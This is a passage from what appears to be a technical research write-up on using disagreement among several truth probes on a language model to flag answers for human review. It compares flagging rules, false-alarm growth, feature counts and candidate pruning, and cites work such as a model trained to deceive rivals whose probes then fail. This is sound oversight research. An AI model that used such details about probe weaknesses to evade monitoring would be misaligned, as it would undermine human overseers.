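| Near-tie | 0.52, 0.47 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Uneven agreement | 0.55, 0.98 | No | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| One unsure | 0.97, about 0.50 | Depends on rounding | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
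| Clash | 0.95, 0.08 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Every measure can flag the clash, but the conflict ratio is 0.5 for both the clash and the near-tie, so any vote-based rule must rate them equally serious. The distance measures all rank the four items in the same order, and with two probes the choice of distance measure hardly matters.

The sign rule flags the near-tie but not the uneven agreement, which seems backwards. In the near-tie, the probes give almost the same probability, and a slight change to either cut-off would remove the disagreement. In the uneven agreement, one probe gives a probability near 0 or 1 and the other gives one near 0.5.

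There is still a good reason to involve a human in the near-tie, because the reported answer is little better than a guess. The same reason applies when the probes agree, as with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.53, which neither the sign rule nor the gap rule would flag. Shared uncertainty therefore needs its own check, and the simplest is the margin |p̄ − 0.5|, the distance of the average probability from the cut-off.

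Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, build a flag from this margin. They subtract from it the average change in the models' outputs when they add a little noise to the input's internal representation, then send low-scoring items to a human. In one task, retrained copies of the language model BERT decided whether two sentences mean the same thing. The flag missed about 40% of wrong answers with one model, about 25% with three and about 15% with 100, although the larger sets also flagged more correct answers.

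In the same experiment, the margin of ten copies had a rank correlation of 0.93 (ignoring the sign) with the probability gap across 100 copies. Among retrained copies, wide gaps mostly occur where the average is near 0.5, so the two measures identify mostly the same items. This may not hold for truth probes, so the margin is useful alongside the gap but cannot replace it. For example, nine candidates at 0.95 and one at 0.08 average 0.86, which gives a large margin even though one candidate disagrees sharply.

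### When one probe is unsure

The item with one unsure probe deserves the most attention, because it may be typical of the questions people want the flag for. If Burns was right that a probe for human opinion stays near 0.5 on questions beyond human knowledge, a set containing that probe and one for the model's own belief will often produce values like 0.97 and 0.50.

The sign rule then flags items more or less at random. An item goes to a human if the second probe gives 0.49 but goes through if it gives 0.51. The two outcomes may not be equally likely. If the human-opinion probe's outputs on these questions are normally distributed around 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it votes "false" 84% of the time, so a small error in its cut-off sends most of the model's confident "true" answers to a human. Adding more probes with outputs near 0.5 makes this worse. If three of them vote independently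 and at random, at least one opposes the confident probe on 88% of items.

The gap rule is more predictable because it flags these items whenever its threshold is below about 0.47 and does not flag them otherwise. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides whether one confident probe and one unsure probe should be enough to involve a human.

When one probe is confident and another is unsure, flagging seems the better default if a wrong answer would be harmful. Although the two probes don't contradict each other, the unsure one might correctly reflect that the model has no information about the answer, while the confident one tracks a political leaning or a fictional character's opinion. Nobody knows which probe tracks truth. By assumption people don't know the answer either, but they can at least decline to act.

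Burns's prediction fails on questions where people are confidently wrong, as with the stolen diamond. The two probes are then confident in opposite answers, so the sign rule and any reasonable gap threshold would flag the disagreement.

### Flagging only confident opposition

Another way to treat unsure probes is to give each candidate three possible votes. With a confidence level t of 0.8, a candidate votes "true" at 0.8 or above, "false" at 0.2 or below, and "unsure" in between. The flag fires only if at least one candidate votes "true" and at least one votes "false":

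max pᵢ ≥ t and min pᵢ ≤ 1 − t.

This three-valued rule flags only the clash among the four items. Any item it flags has opposite votes and a gap of at least 2t − 1, or 0.6 when t is 0.8. An item can meet both conditions without being flagged, as with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30, which differ by 0.65. Lowering t towards 0.5 turns the rule into the sign rule.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related case for a third category. It counts a statement as neither true nor false for a model when the model's knowledge gives too little support to either the statement or its negation, and it introduces datasets with all three labels. The definition concerns one model's knowledge, and applying a third category to votes among several probes is a natural extension, though there seems to be no published test of it.

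A probability near 0.5 is only a rough sign that a statement belongs in this category. CCS, for example, averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.5 whenever the probe gives both answers the same probability, whether that is 0.1 (both rejected), 0.9 (both accepted) or 0.5 (both undecided). A system that uses the three-valued rule should therefore keep the two probabilities separate where possible. Accepting both answers is a contradiction, and suggests that the probe is malfunctioning on that item.

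The three-valued rule saves human time, but it lets through several kinds of error. In the near-tie, no candidate reaches the confidence level, yet the system still reports an answer. Returning "unsure" in all such cases would easily fix this.

An item with only one confident probe also goes unflagged under the three-valued rule, and an ordinary majority vote can then contradict that probe. Suppose one probe gives 0.97 and two others give values near 0.5, each equally likely to fall on either side. If those two are independent, both fall just below 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the vote returns "false" even though the only confident probe indicates "true". Counting only candidates that reach the confidence level towards the reported answer avoids this, but the system then relies entirely on the confident probe, which is a serious risk if that probe tracks the wrong thing.

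Mild opposition is the hardest case to fix. If the right candidate gives 0.25 and all the others give 0.95, the gap is 0.70 but the flag stays off. The 0.25 correctly indicates "false", but not strongly enough to meet the required confidence level. Lowering that level would catch this item but cause more false alarms.

The three-valued rule is also sensitive to scaling errors. A probe whose probabilities all lie between 0.25 and 0.75 can never trigger the flag, however accurate it is, while an overconfident probe can trigger it on almost every item. The rule therefore needs better calibration than the sign rule, and it is a poor choice with only a few dozen labels to set the scales.

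### Selective ensembles

One can also use a statistical test to decide whether a majority is large enough to trust. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) developed one in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* for models whose predictions depend on chance events in training, such as the random starting weights. They define the mode prediction as the answer that most models from the same training procedure would give. A selective ensemble trains n models independently, counts their votes and returns the leading answer only if the lead is statistically significant. Otherwise it abstains, which is equivalent to raising a flag.

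The test computes the probability that n fair coins would split at least as unevenly as the votes did. Ten coins can land in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Of these, 11 have at most one head and 11 have at most one tail, so a 9 to 1 split has a two-sided p-value of 22/1,024, or 0.021. This is below the usual 5% level, so the ensemble returns an answer. An 8 to 2 split has a p-value of 0.109, so the ensemble abstains. With five voters, the ensemble always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063.

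| Number of voters | Smallest majority that passes at 5% | p-value | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0.063 if unanimous | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 0.035 | 0.39 |

Black and colleagues prove that, on any item, a selective ensemble's chance of returning an answer other than the mode prediction is at most the chosen level. In a dataset on German borrowers, at least one pair of single models disagreed on 57% of the test items. Selective ensembles of ten models never contradicted each other on any of the seven datasets. They abstained on 29% of the German items but on only 3% to 6% of items in the other datasets. With five models they abstained on every item, because even five unanimous votes are too few to meet the chosen level.

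However, the mode prediction can be wrong, and Black and colleagues say that predicting it is a different goal from predicting the true label. On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, an ordinary vote among ten models was wrong on 15.7% of items. The selective version abstained on 4.3% and answered 82.0% correctly, which leaves 13.7% answered incorrectly. The test therefore caught only about one error in eight, compared with about a third on images of clothing. A vote among retrained models cannot reveal most of their mistakes because the models make them together.

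For truth probes, the more basic problem is that the voters come from different procedures. One probe may come from labelled examples, another from CCS and a third from a search for something uncorrelated with the first two. Because they aren't random draws from a common distribution, there is no mode for the vote to estimate, and the p-value loses its meaning. The right candidate's answer is the one that matters, and it may be in the minority.

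The last row of the table shows how these goals conflict. As the number of voters grows, the test accepts answers despite larger minorities. A 61 to 39 split among 100 random retrainings is decent evidence about which answer is more common. But among 100 truth probes, the 39 may all track a different feature, possibly the correct one, and the test would still accept the majority's answer. With only three candidates, however carefully chosen, the test could never give an answer.

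Probes that share a gap in their training data could vote unanimously, and with high statistical significance, for the wrong answer. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals in three separate training runs, and fitted a probe to only the ally trials from each run. On rival trials, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.006, almost perfectly backwards in every run. Probes also trained on labelled rival trials scored 1.000.

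Selective ensembles still have a smaller use when a single training method gives unstable results. One can run the method many times and use the binomial test to decide whether its typical answer to an item is clear. If it is, that answer can represent the method in comparisons with other candidates. The ensemble should include only runs that have found the same feature. The near-even split among Farquhar and colleagues' probes would make the ensemble abstain on the affected items, but if the random starting points had happened to favour Alice by 40 to 10, the test would have returned Alice's wrong answers with a tiny p-value.

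### Duplicated probes and the choice of measure

Duplicates arise easily because repeated searches often find the same feature. Suppose three different candidates vote "true", "true" and "false", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The conflict ratio is 1/3 and the gap is 0.8. If the search returns the first candidate eight times, there are ten probes and the conflict ratio falls to 0.1, although the duplicates add no new information. If it returns the third candidate eight times instead, the ratio is 0.2 and the majority answer changes from "true" to "false". The gap remains 0.8 in both cases.

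Duplicates also distort the standard deviation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because both are averages over the candidates. They make the binomial test unreliable, since six copies of one probe vote 6 to 0, which passes. Sign disagreement, the three-valued rule and the gap depend only on the highest and lowest probabilities, so exact copies don't change them. Near-copies with slightly different outputs can widen the gap a little, and each distinct candidate adds another chance of a false alarm.

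Even if the flag is robust, duplicate probes can still change the reported answer, because it goes to whichever side has more votes. If duplicates are likely, it is better to group similar probes and give each group one vote, or to use the answer of the probe with the best record on trusted labels.

If the flag relies on the extremes, a single bad probe can trigger it on every item. Vote shares are less sensitive to bad probes, but for the same reason they can miss cases where only one probe is right. Since the flag is meant to catch cases where a minority is correct, the probability gap seems the best default for a short list of candidates on a reasonable common scale, with a margin check for shared uncertainty. If the scales are poor but the cut-offs are sound, sign disagreement is safer.

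| Situation | Suitable measure | Main weakness | Effect of exact duplicates on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few candidates that may track different things, on a common scale | Probability gap | One bad probe can trigger it | None |
| Aligned cut-offs but unreliable scales | Sign disagreement | Fires by chance when a probe is near 0.5 | None |
| Well-calibrated probes and very little human time | Three-valued rule | Misses mild opposition from the right candidate | None |
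| One chosen probe supplies the reported answer | Deviation from that baseline | Can be as small as half the gap | None |
| Many random retrainings with the same target | Conflict ratio or selective ensemble | Can overrule a correct minority | Change the vote shares and p-values |
| Comparable probes, where overall spread matters more than a lone dissenter | Standard deviation or Jensen–Shannon divergence | A large majority dilutes dissent | Change the averages |

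## How false alarms grow with the number of candidates

A flag that fires when any candidate disagrees will fire more often as the list of candidates grows. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Twenty tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, produce one false positive on average. The size of the problem depends on the number of candidates, how often each one is wrong and how much their errors overlap. The formulas below are ordinary probability, but the measurements come from classifiers built for other tasks, because nobody seems to have measured how false alarms grow with truth probes.

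### Independent errors

Suppose each of k candidates is wrong on a share e of items, and their errors are independent. The candidates all vote the same way only if they are all right, which has probability (1 − e)^k, or all wrong, which has probability e^k. The chance of a sign disagreement is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^k − e^k.

| Candidates | Each wrong on 1% | Each wrong on 5% | Each wrong on 10% |
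|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With two candidates, half of these flags are useful, because a split leaves no majority and a fallback probe chosen from the two is wrong half the time. With ten candidates that are each wrong on 5% of items, the majority is almost never wrong, and fewer than one flag in 10,000 catches an error. Nearly all the flags added by extra candidates are therefore false alarms. Keeping the flag rate at 5% with ten candidates would require each one to be right on 99.5% of items, far above the usual accuracy of probes on unfamiliar questions.

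If the error rates differ, the chance of disagreement becomes 1 − Π(1 − eᵢ) − Πeᵢ, where eᵢ is the error rate of candidate i and Π is the product over all candidates. One weak probe can then cause most of the disagreements. Ten candidates that are each wrong on 1% of items disagree on 10% of them, but replacing one with a probe that is wrong on 20% raises the figure to 27%.

### Overlapping errors

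Probes on the same model tend to fail on the same items, which reduces disagreement. The beta-binomial model is a simple way to calculate by how much. It gives each item its own difficulty, the probability that any one probe gets it wrong, and treats the errors as independent once the difficulty is fixed. Difficulty varies between items according to a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The average error rate is then a/(a + b), and the correlation between two probes' errors is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that all k candidates are right is

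[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)],

and swapping a for b in the numerators gives the chance that they are all wrong.

If each candidate has an error rate of 5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then a = 0.05 and b = 0.95. Ten candidates are then all right on 86.2% of items and all wrong on 0.6%, so they disagree on about 13%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 40%.

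| Candidates, each wrong on 5% | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% | 13% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 16% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% | 23% |

Correlated errors lower the flag rate, but they also let more wrong answers through unflagged. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the majority's answer is wrong on 3.9% of items (settling ties at random). All ten candidates are wrong on 0.6% of items, so about 15% of the majority's wrong answers go unflagged. With independent errors, practically none would.

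However, the correlation between pairs of probes does not determine how fast disagreement grows. Suppose every probe guesses at random on the hardest 10% of items and is always right on the rest. Each probe is then wrong on 5% of items, as before, and the correlation is 0.47, close to the example above. Two candidates disagree on 5% of items, five on 9.4% and ten on just under 10%, and the rate can never exceed 10%. In the beta-binomial model, nearly every item has some small chance of being misclassified by a probe, so the rate keeps rising slowly and can be quite different by k = 100.

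### Bounds that hold for any pattern of errors

Candidates can disagree on an item only if at least one of them is wrong, so the flag rate is at most the sum of their error rates. For ten candidates that are each wrong on 5% of items, the maximum is 50%, which occurs when no two are wrong on the same item. If their errors are independent, the flag rate is about 40%, which is close to that maximum. The flag rate is also at least the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. For example, a probe that is wrong on 30% of items must disagree with one that is wrong on 5% on at least 25% of items.

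*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives an example that reaches the ceiling. Its dataset has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, and four linear classifiers each get a different corner wrong. All four are 75% accurate, the best a linear classifier can do on these points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, but when all four are compared, one disagrees with the other three on each of the 100 points.

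Error rates require trusted labels, but disagreement rates don't. Pick one probe as a reference and write dᵢ for the share of unlabelled items on which candidate i votes differently from it. If every candidate agrees with the reference, they all agree with each other, so

flag rate ≤ the sum of dᵢ over the other k − 1 candidates.

The flag rate is also at least as high as the largest disagreement between any two candidates.

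The upper bound can be loose when the candidates form clusters. Suppose there are two groups of five probes, and any two probes disagree 1% of the time within a group and 10% of the time between groups. Comparing every other probe with a single reference gives a bound of 4 × 1% + 5 × 10% = 54%. But any set of comparisons that connects all the candidates gives a valid bound. Four comparisons within each group and one between the groups lower it to 8 × 1% + 10% = 18%, so the true rate is between 10% and 18%.

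Once every probe has scored the same unlabelled items, counting the disagreements is better than using any bound. The bounds are more useful for deciding whether to add a probe. A new probe can only create a new flag where the existing probes all agree and it differs from them. It therefore raises the flag rate by at most its rate of disagreement with the most similar existing probe. A near-copy adds almost no flags, while a probe that disagrees with its closest match on 20% of items may add up to 20 percentage points.

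Disagreement between two probes also limits how accurate they can both be. Marx and colleagues prove that if a baseline model has error rate R, and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two differ on at most 2R + ε of the items, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. So if two probes give opposite answers on 30% of items, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more, even if none of the items are labelled. Finding out which probe it is requires labels.

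### The probability gap widens too

Using the probability gap instead of votes does not avoid the problem, because the distance between the highest and lowest of k numbers tends to grow with k. Suppose that all the candidates track the same thing, and that each one's score on an item is a common value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Statisticians have tabulated the range of such a sample:

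| Candidates | Expected range | How often the range exceeds 2.77σ | Threshold that it exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 5% | 2.77σ |
| 5 | 2.33σ | 29% | 3.86σ |
| 10 | 3.08σ | 63% | 4.47σ |
| 20 | 3.73σ | 92% | 5.01σ |

A threshold set for two probes therefore gives too many false alarms to be useful with twenty, even though the probes don't really differ. Going from two probes to twenty requires raising the threshold by less than a factor of two.

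In practice σ is unknown. The studentized range handles this by dividing the range by an estimate:

q = (highest score − lowest score) / s,

where s estimates σ from separate data. The thresholds in the last column assume that s is exact. When the estimate is rough, they have to be higher. With ten candidates and an estimate that rests on 20 degrees of freedom (roughly, 20 independent comparisons), the 5% threshold is 5.01 instead of 4.47.

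To estimate s, one can train each probe several times on random resamples of its examples and measure how much its score on the same item varies. A gap that is large compared with this noise suggests that the candidates track different things. The standard deviation of the candidates' own scores on the item would not work as s, because for two candidates it is always half the gap, so the ratio of the gap to s would be 2 for every item. Calibrated log-odds are a better scale than probabilities, which bunch together near 0 and 1 and so make the noise there look smaller than it is.

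Shared noise also reduces the expected range. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected range is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it for ten candidates from 3.08σ to 2.18σ. Another bound on the gap holds however the scores depend on each other. If every candidate is within τ/2 of a reference probe, the gap can't exceed τ. The share of items with a gap above τ is therefore at most the sum of the shares on which each other candidate differs from the reference by more than τ/2.

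### Growth in real sets of classifiers

Studies of predictive multiplicity usually report ambiguity. This equals the rate of sign disagreement if the baseline belongs to the set and only the votes count. Adding a model to the set cannot lower ambiguity.

A large set of models can disagree on far more cases than any two models in it. Marx and colleagues studied COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. A single linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one such model gave a different prediction from the best one.

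The growth slows as more candidates are added. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared two ways of collecting decision trees on a version of COMPAS. Training 500 trees with varied settings and training data gave an ambiguity of 0.48. An algorithm that lists every sufficiently accurate sparse tree found more than two million, with an ambiguity of 0.52. Thousands of times as many models added only four percentage points. If the models' errors had been independent, even at a rate of 5%, 500 models would have disagreed on essentially every item.

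Frohnapfel and colleagues attribute the result to diversity among the models, which comes much more from varying both the training data and the settings than from adding models. In another experiment, they trained 253 trees in each of several ways on US census data about employment. Ambiguity levelled off early as they added trees, but at a lower level when all the trees were trained on the same examples. The simple model of easy and hard items may explain why ambiguity levels off. Accurate models have to agree on the items that the data clearly settle, so they disagree only on contested items, and a few dozen varied models are enough to find most of these. Small trees can also produce only a limited number of answer patterns.

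Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found something similar in neural networks. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, yet those networks disagreed more. Changing the order of the training data, or which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training, generally left more networks close to the best accuracy, and they disagreed less. These results compare different sets of networks, so they don't contradict the rule that ambiguity can only rise as a single set grows. But they do mean that the number of models is a poor guide to how much they will disagree.

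Disagreement among truth probes trained with the same method probably levels off as more probes are added. Farquhar and colleagues' 50 CCS probes split almost evenly between predicting Alice's answers and predicting the right ones, so any ten of them would almost certainly include both kinds, and the other forty could add little except noise. The disagreement rate would then settle near the share of questions Alice gets wrong.

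There is less reason to expect the flag rate to flatten across training methods. The models in these studies all predict the same labels and must be accurate, so they largely agree wherever the labels are clear. A probe that tracks a different target disagrees with the others on its own set of items. Adding a probe for political opinion to a set that already covers human opinion could lead to a whole new group of flagged items, so the flag rate might rise in steps instead of flattening. Such probes can arise in many ways, since Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions change with the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and even simple instructions in the prompt. How far the false alarms grow therefore depends on how many truth-like features a model contains.

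### The dispute over how many truth-like features there are

Burns's estimate of one to three bits implies only two to eight truth-like features. Burns added that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different. That is reasonable for choosing one probe, but a flag raised whenever candidates disagree would be raised far more often with 1,024 of them. If each candidate is independently wrong on 5% of items, eight candidates disagree on 34% of items, while 1,024 disagree on virtually all of them.

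Fabien Roger replied that exponentially many directions could pass the consistency test. In Roger's construction, a model has d activations and stores each fact in a separate one. A fact sets its activation to 1, its negation sets the same activation to −1, and all the others are 0. Any direction whose d entries are each 1 or −1 passes the test perfectly, because it gives every fact a score of 1 or −1 and gives the negation the opposite score. There are 2^d such directions, one for every way of labelling d facts true or false.

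If the candidates included one direction for every possible assignment of "true" and "false" to the facts, half of them would vote "true" on any fact and half would vote "false". The flag would be useless because every item would be flagged with the maximum conflict ratio of 0.5. Trusted labels would not help. Each label would remove half of the remaining directions, but the rest would still be evenly split on every unlabeled fact.

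Roger thought this exact encoding was unlikely in a real network, and suggested a milder version. A network might store groups of facts together, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, and represent truth as a combination of groups. With g groups there are still 2^g consistent combinations, and Roger thought g could be in the hundreds. But labels help in this version, because one label settles a whole group. With ten groups, there are 1,024 candidates, and ten labels, one in each group, are enough to identify the right one.

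One critic objected that a network has too few parameters to compute exponentially many features, and argued that the number of features grows at most a little faster than the square of d. Roger replied that a "feature" here meant only a direction that scores well on the CCS loss, and that there can be exponentially many of those. The two counts are compatible because the network in the construction computes only d quantities, and the 2^d directions are different ways of adding them up.

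Roger's definition is the relevant one for the flag, because a search returns whatever passes the test. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency structure of CCS. Any rule that gives one member of each contrast pair a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0 has a loss of zero, whichever member it picks. When a layer has more activations than there are training questions, a linear probe can usually reproduce any pattern of answers to those questions. With 600 questions, there are 2^600 patterns. Most of these probes would do no better than chance on new questions, so the useful count includes only probes that keep working on questions they were not trained on.

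*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that linear probes can read m separate features from a layer whose number of activations, d, is proportional to s² log m, where s is the maximum number of features active in any one text. For a fixed s, the number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with d. This removes one possible reason to think the list of truth-like features must be short, but it doesn't show that a model uses the capacity for such features. Truth-like features also fit poorly with the assumption that only a few features are active at once. Democrats, Republicans or astrologers would accept or reject almost every claim, so many of these features would be active together, and the number of activations required rises roughly with the square of the number active.

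Experiments have found more than one truth direction, but far fewer than an exponential number. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of truth they studied, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what was left. Repeating this gave five mutually orthogonal directions that worked well on every kind. They then found three more that definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth share, six that only definitional, empirical and fictional truth share, and four specific to each kind. The researchers chose how many directions to extract at each stage, so there may be more.

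*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on ARC (factual questions), MMLU (specialist subjects) and TruthfulQA. In the Qwen and Llama models it tested, the directions were almost at right angles, with cosines no higher than about 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions overlapped more in Gemma-2-2B, with a cosine of 0.30 between ARC and TruthfulQA.

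Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tested whether models use such directions. They looked for sets of orthogonal directions whose removal makes a model stop answering "Yes" to simple true statements, such as those about cities and chemical elements. Mixtures of five directions, the most they tried, changed the answer every time in Qwen2.5-7B and 97% of the time in Gemma-2-9B. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figure fell from 100% with two directions to 54% with three and 27% with five. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, which studies small models, found that the larger the share of facts a model can't produce, the further a single direction falls behind a full linear probe. If larger models behave the same way, candidates will multiply on the questions where the model knows least.

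None of this gives a value for k, because orthogonal directions need not be different features. Suppose 20 activations each hold a noisy copy of the same truth signal. A search for orthogonal probes would find 20 good ones, although there is only one feature. If each copy is wrong on 5% of items and the noise is independent, the probes disagree on 64% of items, but never because they track different ideas of truth. Averaging the 20 scores into a single candidate would remove most of the noise and the flags it causes.

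The angle between two probes is a poor measure of how differently they behave. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. A version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%. This version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items, so comparing scores is a better way to judge how many distinct candidates a set contains than comparing weights.

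On this evidence, Burns's estimate seems plausible for the number of features that work across many kinds of statement, but much too low for the number that can pass a consistency test. A flag will have to handle all the candidates that can pass the test unless something shortens the list first.

### Requiring two dissenters

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to flag an item only if each answer gets at least two votes, so that one disagreeing candidate isn't enough. If each candidate is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the others, this lowers the flag rate for ten candidates from 40% to about 9%.

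| Candidates | One dissenter is enough | At least two dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% |

The rule only delays the growth in false alarms. Requiring a fixed share of candidates to dissent would stop it. If more than 10% must dissent, the flag rate is 9% with ten candidates and 1% with 100. But the longer the list, the more candidates a correct minority needs to raise the flag.

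The rule also prevents fewer flags when errors overlap, because probes that fail together provide the second vote it requires. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5, it lowers the flag rate from 13% to 8%. It no longer flags items on which nine candidates are wrong and one is right, so the share of wrong answers that go unflagged rises from about 15% to 30%.

Even this understates the risk, since it treats the candidates as interchangeable. In the case that matters most for truth probes, one candidate tracks what the model takes to be true, and nine others share a mistake, perhaps because they all track human opinion. Suppose the right candidate gives the correct answer on 95% of such items, and each of the others departs from the shared mistake on 5% of them. The sign rule flags 97% of these items. The two-dissenter rule flags 35%, mainly when one of the nine departs from the shared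 mistake.

Suppose 20 items in 1,000 are of this kind and the other 980 are ordinary items with independent errors. The two-dissenter rule saves people about 310 reviews but misses about 12 more wrong answers. That might be a good tradeoff for sorting routine claims, but it is a bad one when the flag is meant to catch errors that people would otherwise never notice, because nearly all the wrong answers in this example are among those 20 items.

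Duplicates weaken the rule further. If the search returns the same faulty probe twice, its errors count as two dissenters and the protection disappears.

A better version takes the second vote from another probe for the same feature. Each candidate gets two probes trained on different examples, and the pair's vote counts only when both give the same answer. A single feature can then still raise the flag, but a random error by one probe can't. With ten pairs, a 5% error rate and independent errors, the flag rate falls to about 2.5%. But the two probes in a pair are likely to share many of their errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the pairs are otherwise independent, the rate is about 23%, still well below the 40% for ten single probes. There seems to be no published test of this method on truth probes. It also requires a way to tell whether two probes have found the same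 feature. The obvious measure is the correlation between their scores on unlabelled items, provided the rival features give different answers on some of those items.

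## Which candidates should get a vote

One useless candidate can ruin the flag. If all the other candidates always agree and one more gives random answers, it will disagree with them about half the time. The sign rule will then flag about half of all items, and nearly all of those flags will be false alarms. This is a strong reason for pruning, which means removing candidates before the vote.

Pruning can remove the right candidate. In the earlier example, one candidate tracks what the model takes to be true and nine others share a mistake. With all ten voting, the sign rule flags 97% of the affected items. Without the right candidate, it flags 37%, and only because one of the nine happens to depart from the shared mistake. A confident, unanimous answer is then no longer guaranteed to match the right candidate's answer, and nothing in the output shows that this guarantee is gone.

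A candidate should lose its vote only on strong evidence, because removing the right one lets through errors that nobody sees. Keeping a bad candidate wastes people's time, but they will soon notice.

The evidence needed to detect a bad candidate depends on what is wrong with it. A weak candidate tracks truth but makes many random errors, which show up on any fair sample of trusted labels. A spurious candidate tracks some other feature that matches truth on many items. For example, a probe that tracks human opinion does well on questions that people answer correctly. Detecting a spurious candidate requires items on which truth and the other feature give different answers.

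### Training loss and consistency

The easiest test to run uses only the training loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a language model believes to be false. For their simpler probes, they fitted one to each of six layers and averaged the outputs, leaving out any layer with a training loss of 0.6 or more. On their evenly balanced data, the best constant guess has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A calibrated probe that was 71% confident in every answer would have a loss of about 0.6. All six layers passed, the worst with a loss of 0.51. The test is a sensible safeguard against a failed training run and uses up no trusted labels, but a spurious probe passes easily if the feature it detects matches the training labels.

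A low loss means even less for probes trained by consistency, since any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy CCS perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues support that result with a second theorem, which starts from any existing probe and any list of desired answers. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the list produces a probe that gives exactly the desired answers. The loss stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 symmetrically, which requires a small correction to the original formula.

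Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never find them. The paper's experiments examine what training does find. In one, the researchers asked the language model Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other label-free methods classified sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to chance with it. The other two methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, some perfectly.

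A more realistic version replaced the random word with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. But training on labelled easy questions does not fully protect a probe. Canavan and colleagues tested probes trained this way, among others. They added punctuation to one of two maths solutions or changed its tense, regardless of which solution was correct, and found that the more salient features did the most damage.

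Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the contrast pairs vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods gave the same answers more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. So candidates from different training methods are not necessarily independent.

Passing a consistency test is a reason to put a probe on the list of candidates, but it cannot justify giving it a vote. Failing the test still counts against the probe.

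### Planting distractors on purpose

The banana experiment tests a training method, because the researchers retrained the probes on the altered prompts. Testing one finished candidate instead means freezing the probe, adding an irrelevant feature to each item at random, and measuring how often the probe's answer follows the feature. This needs no trusted labels, so the sample can be large. With 400 items, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a candidate that follows the feature on 60% of them is clearly above the 50% expected by chance. Scoring both versions of every item and counting the changed answers is more sensitive.

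The feature must really be irrelevant, as "banana" is. Alice's opinion may not be, because the prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A model could reasonably treat her opinion as evidence, and the right candidate would then track it too. Farquhar and colleagues add that their probes may have tracked only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion.

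Planted distractors also reveal only the features somebody thought to plant. For a competing feature such as human opinion, a better test uses items where that feature and the truth give different answers. Jayabahu calls it "perfect aliasing" when the two always agree, as they did on the ally trials. Adding labelled rival trials separated them, but the mixed training also used about twice as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement in scores.

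Ying and colleagues built a dataset that separates literal truth from what the user expects. Its prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as a lie. On this dataset, a probe that tracks literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that tracks whether the model meets expectations should have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably under that prompt.

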